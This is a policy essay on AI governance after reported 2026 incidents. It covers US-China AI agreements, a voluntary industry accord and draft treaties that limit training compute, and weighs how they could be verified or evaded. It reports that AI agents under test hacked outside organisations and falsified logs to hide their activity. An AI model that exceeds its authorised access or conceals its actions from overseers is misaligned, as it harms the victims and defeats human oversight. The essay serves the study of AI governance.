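Renewing temporary laws can become a habit. Congress, for example, put end dates on the American tax cuts of 2017 partly to make them look cheaper. Underhill and Ayres report that these dates reduced the projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics predicted that Congress would renew the cuts, and in 2025 it made most of those for individuals permanent. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that temporary laws lack many of the benefits claimed for them and harm the political process.

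American states have more experience of serious reviews. According to the Mercatus Center, most state reviews come every four to twelve years, and officials collect data, interview the people affected and examine the accounts before recommending whether to keep, change, merge or abolish the law or agency. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) credits the Texas commission that does this work with saving $17 for every dollar spent on it. That is impressive if accurate, but it measures savings, not whether the laws improved. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds that the benefits vary a lot between states, and that end dates become symbolic unless legislators must actively choose to keep a law and are willing to let it lapse.

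A real review needs enough time for debate and the power to keep some provisions while dropping others, and the Commons had neither in 2020. It also needs a record written by someone other than the people using the powers. The 2014 Act came with an independent report, while Congress renewed the phone records programme in 2011 largely on the basis of the government's own account.

Sunset clauses are much safer for measures that grant new powers than for those that impose limits. Most emergency laws give a government extra powers, so citizens regain their ordinary rights when the laws expire. When an arms control treaty expires, governments are free to build more weapons. A lapse of the Dodd-Frank Act, which restrained banks, would have carried a similar danger.

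For an agreement that limits something dangerous, Harstad's alternative is usually safer. The parties would have to renegotiate by a set date, but the old limits would stay in force until they agreed on new ones. A government that fears being trapped could still insist on a right to withdraw. To leave, it would have to give notice and take the blame, which is harder than letting an agreement expire.

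## What governments and companies agreed after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that systems under test had broken into real organisations. About eleven weeks after the best-known break-in, the US government announced two agreements, one with China and one with six American technology companies. After Chernobyl, negotiators took sixteen weeks to agree on their conventions. The AI agreements are far shorter and require much less, but they are the best evidence so far of how governments act in haste after an AI accident.

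### The summer's incidents

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents, which ran on its models, could hack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and that they falsified logs to hide their activity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

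These incidents caused no large-scale harm and were tiny compared with the disaster that the Harris brothers expect will force an emergency treaty. A worse accident might produce stronger agreements or more carelessly drafted ones.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and the White House published the results on the night of 25 September. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two steps but calls the subject artificial intelligence.

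Beijing had confirmed in May, before the July break-in, that China and the United States would hold talks on governing AI, as both were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that China gave no date and the United States had made no similar announcement. The first round took place in September as part of the regular trade talks, shortly before the presidents met, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The break-in did not create the dialogue, but it probably sped it up and gave both governments a reason to add the incident channel.

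The announcement did not define which incidents count, and experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would have counted under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. The channel connects only two governments, so it would not have helped Australia under either threshold.

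The United States also could not have warned China about a problem it didn't know about. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, explain in Delo, a Slovenian newspaper, that no federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. So in July, the channel would have depended on OpenAI choosing to tell Washington.

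China's government can put far more pressure on companies than Washington can, and it has sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. But Lizzi Lee and Hedlin report that some agencies lack the technical skill to assess these models. Many of the best experts work at private institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. Both governments would need better information from their own companies before they could tell each other much.

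Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the plan more fully in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the channel was for "serious incidents", but he does not seem to have defined the term. Exchanging test methods would be useful, but this was one government's expectation, and the terms published in September had mentioned only an exchange of views.

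### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory duties.

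Each company promises four layers of control:

- It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company deals with any problems.

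The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. The summer's incidents clearly influenced the promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

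The promise about hacking is hard to apply. OpenAI intended the agents in its July test to hack something, so any dispute would be about how far they were supposed to go, and the company would be the first to judge. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither sets a common testing method nor provides for a government-appointed auditor, so companies can presumably choose and pay their own. Lizzi Lee and Hedlin want an industry association or a government agency to choose and pay the auditors instead, since auditors may be reluctant to upset a client.

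They also object that the accord does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. This is the most serious criticism, because a company can keep all four promises without telling anyone outside about an accident. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team might prevent that. But if the committee also ignored a warning, the accord would not require the company to tell the government.

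The government is not well equipped to check for itself either. Lizzi Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of its main AI testing centre at $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, so the American budget comes to about $250,000 per model. The comparison is a little unfair, since the British institute also tests American models, but it gives an idea of how much testing the companies will have to do themselves. The administration has a framework for reviewing advanced models but had not published it by September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a campaign for AI regulation, argues that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes its own rules.

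Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, complains that the accord does not cover autonomous weapons and cannot compel anyone to act. Both points are correct, though the omission of weapons is easier to defend, because companies can promise to control their own models, but governments decide how armies use them. Mahmood also says the accord fails to regulate AI agents that start cyberattacks. That criticism seems too harsh, given the accord's promise about hacking.

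The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thinks Sacks treated the matter as settled. If officials also consider it settled, the accord could make a stronger law less likely.

### Human control of military decisions

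Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

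These are different rules. If a drone picks its own target during a battle that a general ordered, it breaks the first rule but probably not the second, since a human launched the operation. The two governments would have had to choose between them in a written text, but VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

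China might not describe the understanding in the same way. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. That account does not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* likewise mentions a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

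The two countries had done better in 2024, when they agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covers much less, but everyone can recognise the decision it refers to.

Even a precise rule might miss an important danger. According to War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on security policy, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring. The publication also cites research in which some language models tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. A human officer who acted on such a report or recommendation would satisfy both of Bessent's versions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI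 errors could start or escalate a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

### The five tests

All these arrangements do badly on the five tests, although the accord at least provides for some checking:

| | Incident channel | Dialogue | White House Accord | Military understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI incidents that concern the two countries | Risks and benefits; test methods too, according to Bessent | Advanced models of the companies that signed | Military decisions involving AI |
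| Precision | "Incident" and "serious" not defined | Broad subject, no required result | "Robust" controls and "unintended" access left to companies | Two versions; "major" not defined |
| Verification | None | None | Internal team and outside auditor | None announced |
| Response to breach | None | None | Company must fix problems; no penalty | None announced |
| Means of change | Further talks | Further talks | Company meetings; possible later law | Further talks; no text to amend |

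Haste may explain some of the missing definitions. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents lists the facts that a country must report and requires contact points that others can reach at any hour. The United States and China could have copied both provisions in September without accepting inspections. Instead, the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" four days before Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of SI within 60 days.

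Haste does not explain the lack of duties and penalties well. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he again opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Six more months of talks with the same president would probably have produced clearer wording but few firm obligations.

The choice of negotiators may have mattered too. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (2026). They agreed to nothing binding, although R Street had worried that finance officials might do so because binding commitments look like achievements. But they also left out practical details that engineers might have asked for. Linking AI to trade also creates a risk that a government angry about chips will neglect the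 incident channel. On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures.

### Judging them as confidence-building measures

War on the Rocks defends the steps between the United States and China by judging them as confidence-building measures, a lower standard than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other so that neither starts a war by accident, and they often lack verification and enforcement. The steps are not arms control because they neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power. War on the Rocks also doubts that an AI arms control treaty is possible at present, since cheating would be hard to detect and neither country wants to give up potential military advantages.

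Similar measures became more useful during and after the Cold War. The Hotline Agreement eventually led to Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Obama used this system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships.

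Some agreements have also failed. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, but adds that when a country breaks an agreement, the breach can give others early warning of trouble.

Chris McGuire thinks September's results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, it makes little sense to complain that the channel has no inspectors. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation.

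This defence is convincing on verification but less so on vagueness. The 1963 hotline was also a confidence-building measure, and the agreement that set it up specified the route of the cable. A channel for emergencies needs people to answer it and a shared idea of when to use it. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology magazine, reports that the White House did not say when the new channel would begin operating or what information each side would share.

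The defence also does not apply to the White House Accord, which is meant to control what companies do. It applies only partly to the military understanding. Telling a rival how you intend to use AI may build confidence, but a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions limits conduct, and neither side can see whether the other is keeping it.

### What it is too early to judge

By 21 November the two governments had held only one round of the dialogue, in September, and had recently confirmed a second for the 27th. Whether the meetings produce a definition of a serious incident and a list of people to call will matter more than how many there are. Even then, outsiders may find the channel hard to judge. If nobody uses it, there may have been nothing serious to report, or a government may not have known about an accident or may have preferred to keep quiet. Triolo thinks the channel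 could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

Nobody can yet tell whether the accord's audits will be strict, because the companies have barely had time to arrange them. An early sign of strictness would be an auditor's report that criticised a company and led it to delay or change a model. A series of favourable reports would be ambiguous, since either good controls or lenient auditors could produce them.

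It is also unclear whether the accord will delay a law or help to prepare one. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up, is working on ways for the government to learn about hacking and other AI incidents, though it is not a regulator. The Republicans did badly in the November elections, so the next Congress may be more willing to require companies to report accidents. Trump could still veto a bill he thought would slow the industry.

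## What a rushed international AI agreement would probably get wrong

The arrangements of 2026 put no limits on AI development. After a worse accident, governments might try to agree on limits within weeks, and they would probably start from an existing text. The texts available now avoid some of the mistakes that hurried negotiators would make, but they leave several of the hardest problems unsolved.

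Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States wrote a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, could kill everyone if companies build it soon. Their treaty would halt work towards it, possibly for decades.

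Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a milder "conditional" treaty. Companies could keep building powerful models, but AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, could order a pause if they found the risk unacceptable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses how such limits should end, a question most other proposals neglect.

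| | Draft superintelligence treaty | Conditional treaty | Plan for ending limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Ban on the largest training runs | Outside audits of the largest models | Assumes a cap on training |
| Parties | United States and China first, then all countries | Must include the United States and China | Assumes NATO countries and China |
| Duration | Unlimited | Not specified | Five years, then two more if the parties agree |
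| Left open | Technical annexes; conditions for lifting the limits | Where to set the threshold; how to audit models | The conditions for relaxing the cap |

### A limit that weakens every year

All three texts rely on a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. More calculation has usually produced more capable models. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²².

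Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, citing Ho and colleagues (2024). If they are right, after two years developers could stay within a fixed limit on training computation and still build a model that would once have taken nine times as much. If the amount fell by a factor of six each year, they could build one that would once have taken 36 times as much.

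Both rates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, but their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall per year. They used data up to 2023 on how well models predict text, so the estimate may not fit newer training methods. Six-fold lies just beyond the fast end of their range and is best treated as a pessimistic assumption. If the true yearly rate were up to two times lower or higher than six-fold, the two-year figure would be between 9 and 144. A treaty might also slow the trend by limiting the large training runs in which researchers test many new methods.

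| Yearly fall in calculation needed | Loosening after 2 years | Loosening after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3 times | 20 times |
| 3-fold | 9 times | 243 times |
| 5.3-fold | 28 times | about 4,100 times |
| 6-fold | 36 times | about 7,800 times |

The draft treaty has already aged in this way. Scher and colleagues set their limit a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used to train its V3 model, partly to leave room for better methods. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls three-fold each year, that margin lasts one year. A government that adopted the draft today without changing the number would be allowing new models about as capable as V3. V3 is not very alarming, but the same limit would allow more capable models every year. The 10,000-ton limit on cruisers would have failed just as quickly if shipbuilders had learned each year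 to fit the same guns and armour into a third of the weight.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold regularly. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review include one for governments to meet at least once a year to do this and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. The superintelligence draft lets the head of its technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency. But the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so a government whose companies had just found a better method could restore the old threshold by doing nothing.

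It would be safer for the limit to fall by a set fraction each year unless both governments agreed to keep it. None of the three texts includes such a schedule. A falling limit would make monitoring harder, however. The draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100s, advanced Nvidia chips, from monitoring. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If methods improved three-fold a year, that allowance would have to fall to about two chips after two years and less than one after three to give the same assurance.

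This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, although they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, which is roughly equal to two years of ordinary progress. Their draft would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so monitoring might be feasible for large projects, but a few people with a new idea would be much harder to find.

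Negotiators in a hurry would probably leave research out of the agreement because it is contentious. The cap might then slow AI development, but Finke points out that it would not pause it, since developers could still improve their methods and data.

Negotiators would also have trouble choosing a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals whose main thresholds ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference, though some of these would trigger oversight and others a ban. Tired delegates might pick something in between, much as the American and Soviet governments settled on a 150-kiloton limit for underground nuclear tests in 1974.

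### What a training limit would miss

A company can train an existing model further, often with much less computation than the original training took. A hastily written agreement might count only the computation used in the original training. Scher and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate the treaty. They counted between 50 and 100 models above their main limit in mid-2025, and anyone can download many of these. But they do not specify in their definitions whether several training runs on the same model count together. A developer could split a forbidden run into ten smaller runs that are each permitted, and inspectors who objected would have no clear rule to cite.

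Some ways of making AI more capable need little or no extra training. A model can often solve harder problems if it does more calculation while answering, which a training limit does not restrict. A developer can also give a small model some of a stronger model's abilities by training it on the stronger model's answers, and only the small model's own modest training counts towards the limit. Under the superintelligence draft, inspectors would see the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and might notice that it came from a stronger model, but nobody would check smaller runs.

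A rule that applied only when a company released a product would miss models the company was still testing or using internally. For example, OpenAI was only testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Both treaty proposals deal with this fairly well because they regulate development. Scholefield and colleagues want public testers to examine a model at intervals while the company is building it.

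Military systems would probably be the most deliberate omission. Scholefield and colleagues write only that their treaty would "ideally" cover them. Scher and colleagues do cover military data centres but would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive ones. If governments exempted their armed forces altogether, they could move a forbidden project into a military laboratory. In the displacement formula, h would then be at least 1, because the project would be no safer there. More drafting time might not help, since the governments with the most advanced military AI would have the strongest reasons to refuse to include it. In 1986, the American government resisted reporting accidents with nuclear weapons for similar reasons.

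The most serious mismatch is that a disaster large enough to force an agreement would probably involve an existing model, while the superintelligence draft is mainly designed to stop people from training new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe, governments must also control how people use it, and that this would require more intrusive measures.

If governments had adopted the draft a week after the Hugging Face break-in, companies would have had to stop training larger models but could have kept running the ones they had. The conditional treaty fits that accident better because it requires audits of each company's security and safety procedures. The proposal also calls for companies to report harmful incidents, which would have given governments information they lacked in July. Neither text provides a ready-made response to an AI system that is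 already out of control.

### Promises that nobody can check yet

Governments can already find the largest data centres. A site with 100,000 advanced chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its buildings, power lines and waste heat. Governments can also trace many chip sales because so few companies are involved in making the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Even so, Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China.

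Smaller sites are harder to find, but they can still break the limit:

| H100 chips at one site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | a little over a day | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

These estimates come from Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run efficiently. At the 2025 price, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, a small sum for a government or a large company. A secret site of that size could exceed the limit in under two weeks, and foreign intelligence agencies might never notice it.

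With present chips, outsiders cannot reliably tell from a distance whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. The draft treaty would therefore put inspectors and cameras inside. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the cables between chips, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than ordinary use does. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

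Monitoring built into chips might eventually replace some of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop a version secure enough for rival governments. Adding it to existing chips might take another year or two.

It is harder still to check that people are not using a permitted model for something dangerous, such as designing a better one. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but that may no longer be true. Governments also cannot verify that a model is harmless, because testers can find dangerous abilities but cannot show that they have found them all. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. This is a problem for the treaty they propose, which depends on public testers being satisfied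 that a model's risk is acceptable.

Scholefield and colleagues rank the main verification methods by feasibility: customs and financial records first, then satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and last, monitoring devices in the chips. A rushed agreement would be easier to verify if it relied on the first two. Governments could promise to declare every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced chips and to report chip sales, and others could begin checking within weeks. A promise never to build "dangerous AI" would sound much better at a summit but be nearly impossible to verify.

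Even a carefully written agreement can set deadlines that countries can't meet. The draft's fifth article gives countries 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100 chips and move it to a declared site, but according to one of its appendices, the smallest groups would take up to two years. The deadline G20 leaders set for derivatives in 2009 was similarly unrealistic.

A worse fault in the draft is that the United States and China could each block a surprise inspection of its own secret site. When a country asks to inspect a suspicious site, the host must grant access within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's council, which initially consists of those two countries, has approved the visit by consensus. In the Iran deal, by contrast, Iran and its two most sympathetic partners together could not block access. The draft's limit of 20 surprise inspections a year in each country is generous,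 and matches the number American officials had wanted in the Soviet Union in 1960, but the veto could prevent all of them.

### Two countries are not enough

A rushed agreement would probably begin with the United States and China, because two governments can negotiate faster than fifty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years, though it is unclear how close anyone would then be to superintelligence. An agreement between the two could therefore provide more time, but other countries would have to join it.

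To verify an agreement, the United States and China would need help from places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands to monitor chip production properly. TSMC, ASML and some of the main makers of the fast memory used in AI chips are outside both countries. Taiwan's political status makes cooperation with it especially awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

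Their draft gives other countries a strong reason to join, because only members could buy AI chips freely. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives. New members would have little influence, however. They could recommend amendments, but any amendment the United States and China agreed on would take effect for everyone. A member that left would have to give up its large groups of chips or disable them under supervision. As a last resort, members could use force against any country trying to build superintelligence.

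A council of two countries would allow quick decisions in an emergency, but many governments might refuse to join. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. On one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. India or France might see a council of two the same way. Hatz also notes that governing through a small club of advanced countries can deepen inequality between states, a complaint critics have long made about the nuclear system.

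A better rushed agreement might start with two countries but give real votes to countries that join later. The council would decide more slowly as it grew, so the technical body would need the power to make urgent changes on its own.

### When should the limits end or tighten?

Governments would be more willing to stop AI development if they knew what would allow it to start again. The superintelligence draft has no end date and leaves the conditions for lifting the limits "open to debate". It suggests several, including years of success in solving safety problems and agreement among experts that the methods work.

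Older treaties provide little help. Finke examined eight cases, from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and found none that set out conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most explained only how a dissatisfied country could leave. Finke then judged possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by several standards, including whether they reflect the real danger and whether everyone can see when countries have met them:

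| Condition for relaxing the limit | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| No AI accidents for a period | Medium | High |
| Creation of one global AI project | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparation | High | Medium |

One researcher's judgements suggest that a rushed agreement might set a date for lifting its limits on AI, because a date is the easiest condition to write quickly. It is also among the worst guides to whether AI has become safe. If the condition were instead a period without accidents, meeting it would mostly show that the permitted models were safe, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose.

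Finke would impose the limits immediately and defer the conditions for relaxing them. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions. If the parties still disagreed, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This deferral is better than the one in the WHO Pandemic Agreement because the protection would start before the hardest negotiation was finished. But the limits would disappear if the parties could not agree on an extension, so Harstad's default of keeping the old terms in force would be safer.

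Finke also focuses on when to relax the limits and proposes no rule for tightening them. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell three-fold each year, then after five years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models that once took 2.4 × 10²⁶. That is more than twice the level at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI made companies report to the government. The superintelligence draft requires a review conference every three years. At the same rate, its limit would in effect loosen 27-fold in that time unless the technical body acted earlier.

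The texts also differ on withdrawal. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a major AI data centre has taken, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. The shorter period may reassure a government that fears being trapped, but it gives the other members little time to react if one leaves to race ahead.

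Drafting in advance cannot settle all of this. The superintelligence draft leaves the definition of an AI chip, the methods for monitoring chip factories and other technical matters to unwritten annexes. It also lacks an article on signature or entry into force, so it is unclear whether countries could join before the annexes were finished. The Pandemic Agreement shows that much can depend on when countries are allowed to join.

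### A flawed agreement or a delay?

By the earlier comparison, signing a flawed text is better than waiting if f + r(1 − f) > q × w. Here f is the share of a sound text's protection that the flawed text provides immediately, r is the chance that the flawed text is later repaired, q is the chance of getting a sound text by waiting, and w is the share of the benefit that would still be available by then.

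Fast progress in AI lowers w, because governments may have little left to prevent by the time they agree on a better text. It also makes verification harder while they wait, since more chips will be in circulation and more countries may have built secret sites. Weak verification can push f below zero, either because it gives false assurance or because an honest country stops while a rival secretly continues. Frozen definitions lower r, because companies will plan around any fixed number in the main text and some will lobby to keep it. Putting the number in an annex that a technical body can change would raise r considerably.

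Some invented numbers show how the balance can shift:

| Case | f | r | q | w | Signing | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest text that others can check, fast progress | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Same text, slow progress | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Text that nobody can check, fast progress | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

Fast progress weakens the case for waiting, but it also makes later repairs less valuable. If the repair in the first row came when only 30 per cent of the benefit was left, signing would be worth about 0.25. That is still better than waiting, but it depends mostly on the protection the text gave at the start. Negotiators who expect AI to advance quickly should therefore not accept a useless text in the hope of improving it later.

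People who distrust haste have to assume either that there is plenty of time or that a hasty text would do harm. Romano could reasonably assume there was time in banking, because banks would still need regulating a few years after a crash, but that assumption is riskier for AI. If w is close to zero, waiting is worth almost nothing, and any text with a positive value is better. Dodge and Hochberg don't need to assume there is time, because they assume a hasty agreement would do harm through Chinese cheating.

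The best reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that governments can limit their promises to what they can check, as the 1963 test ban did by leaving out underground explosions. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that a treaty covering only large data centres and chip sales would restrain little, and that politicians might treat the problem as solved. That is a real danger, but a government that cheated on such a treaty would gain far less than one that cheated on a broad ban while the other side obeyed it.

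People who see a crisis as the only chance for an agreement must assume that the first text would do some good and that a better one would be very unlikely later. Nuclear history gives them some support. Hatz describes how governments briefly but seriously discussed giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear technology after the Second World War. But none of those plans succeeded, so a crisis can get a bold proposal taken seriously without making rivals accept it. An agreement prompted by an AI disaster might also come too late. If the model that caused the disaster had already spread or escaped control, a limit on future training would give little protection, however quickly governments signed.

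The case for preparation makes two doubtful assumptions, that governments have time to prepare and that their drafts will still fit when they need them. Christiano sees some risk of AI systems taking control within a year, while secure monitoring on chips may take two to five years. The superintelligence draft may have lost its safety margin in one year.

But governments could do much of the useful work more quickly. They could start counting chips, train inspectors and agree on whom to call in an emergency without first deciding whether they will ever sign a treaty. The drafts could also replace the fixed threshold with a formula that lowers it as training methods improve, so negotiators would not have to choose a new number in the middle of a crisis.
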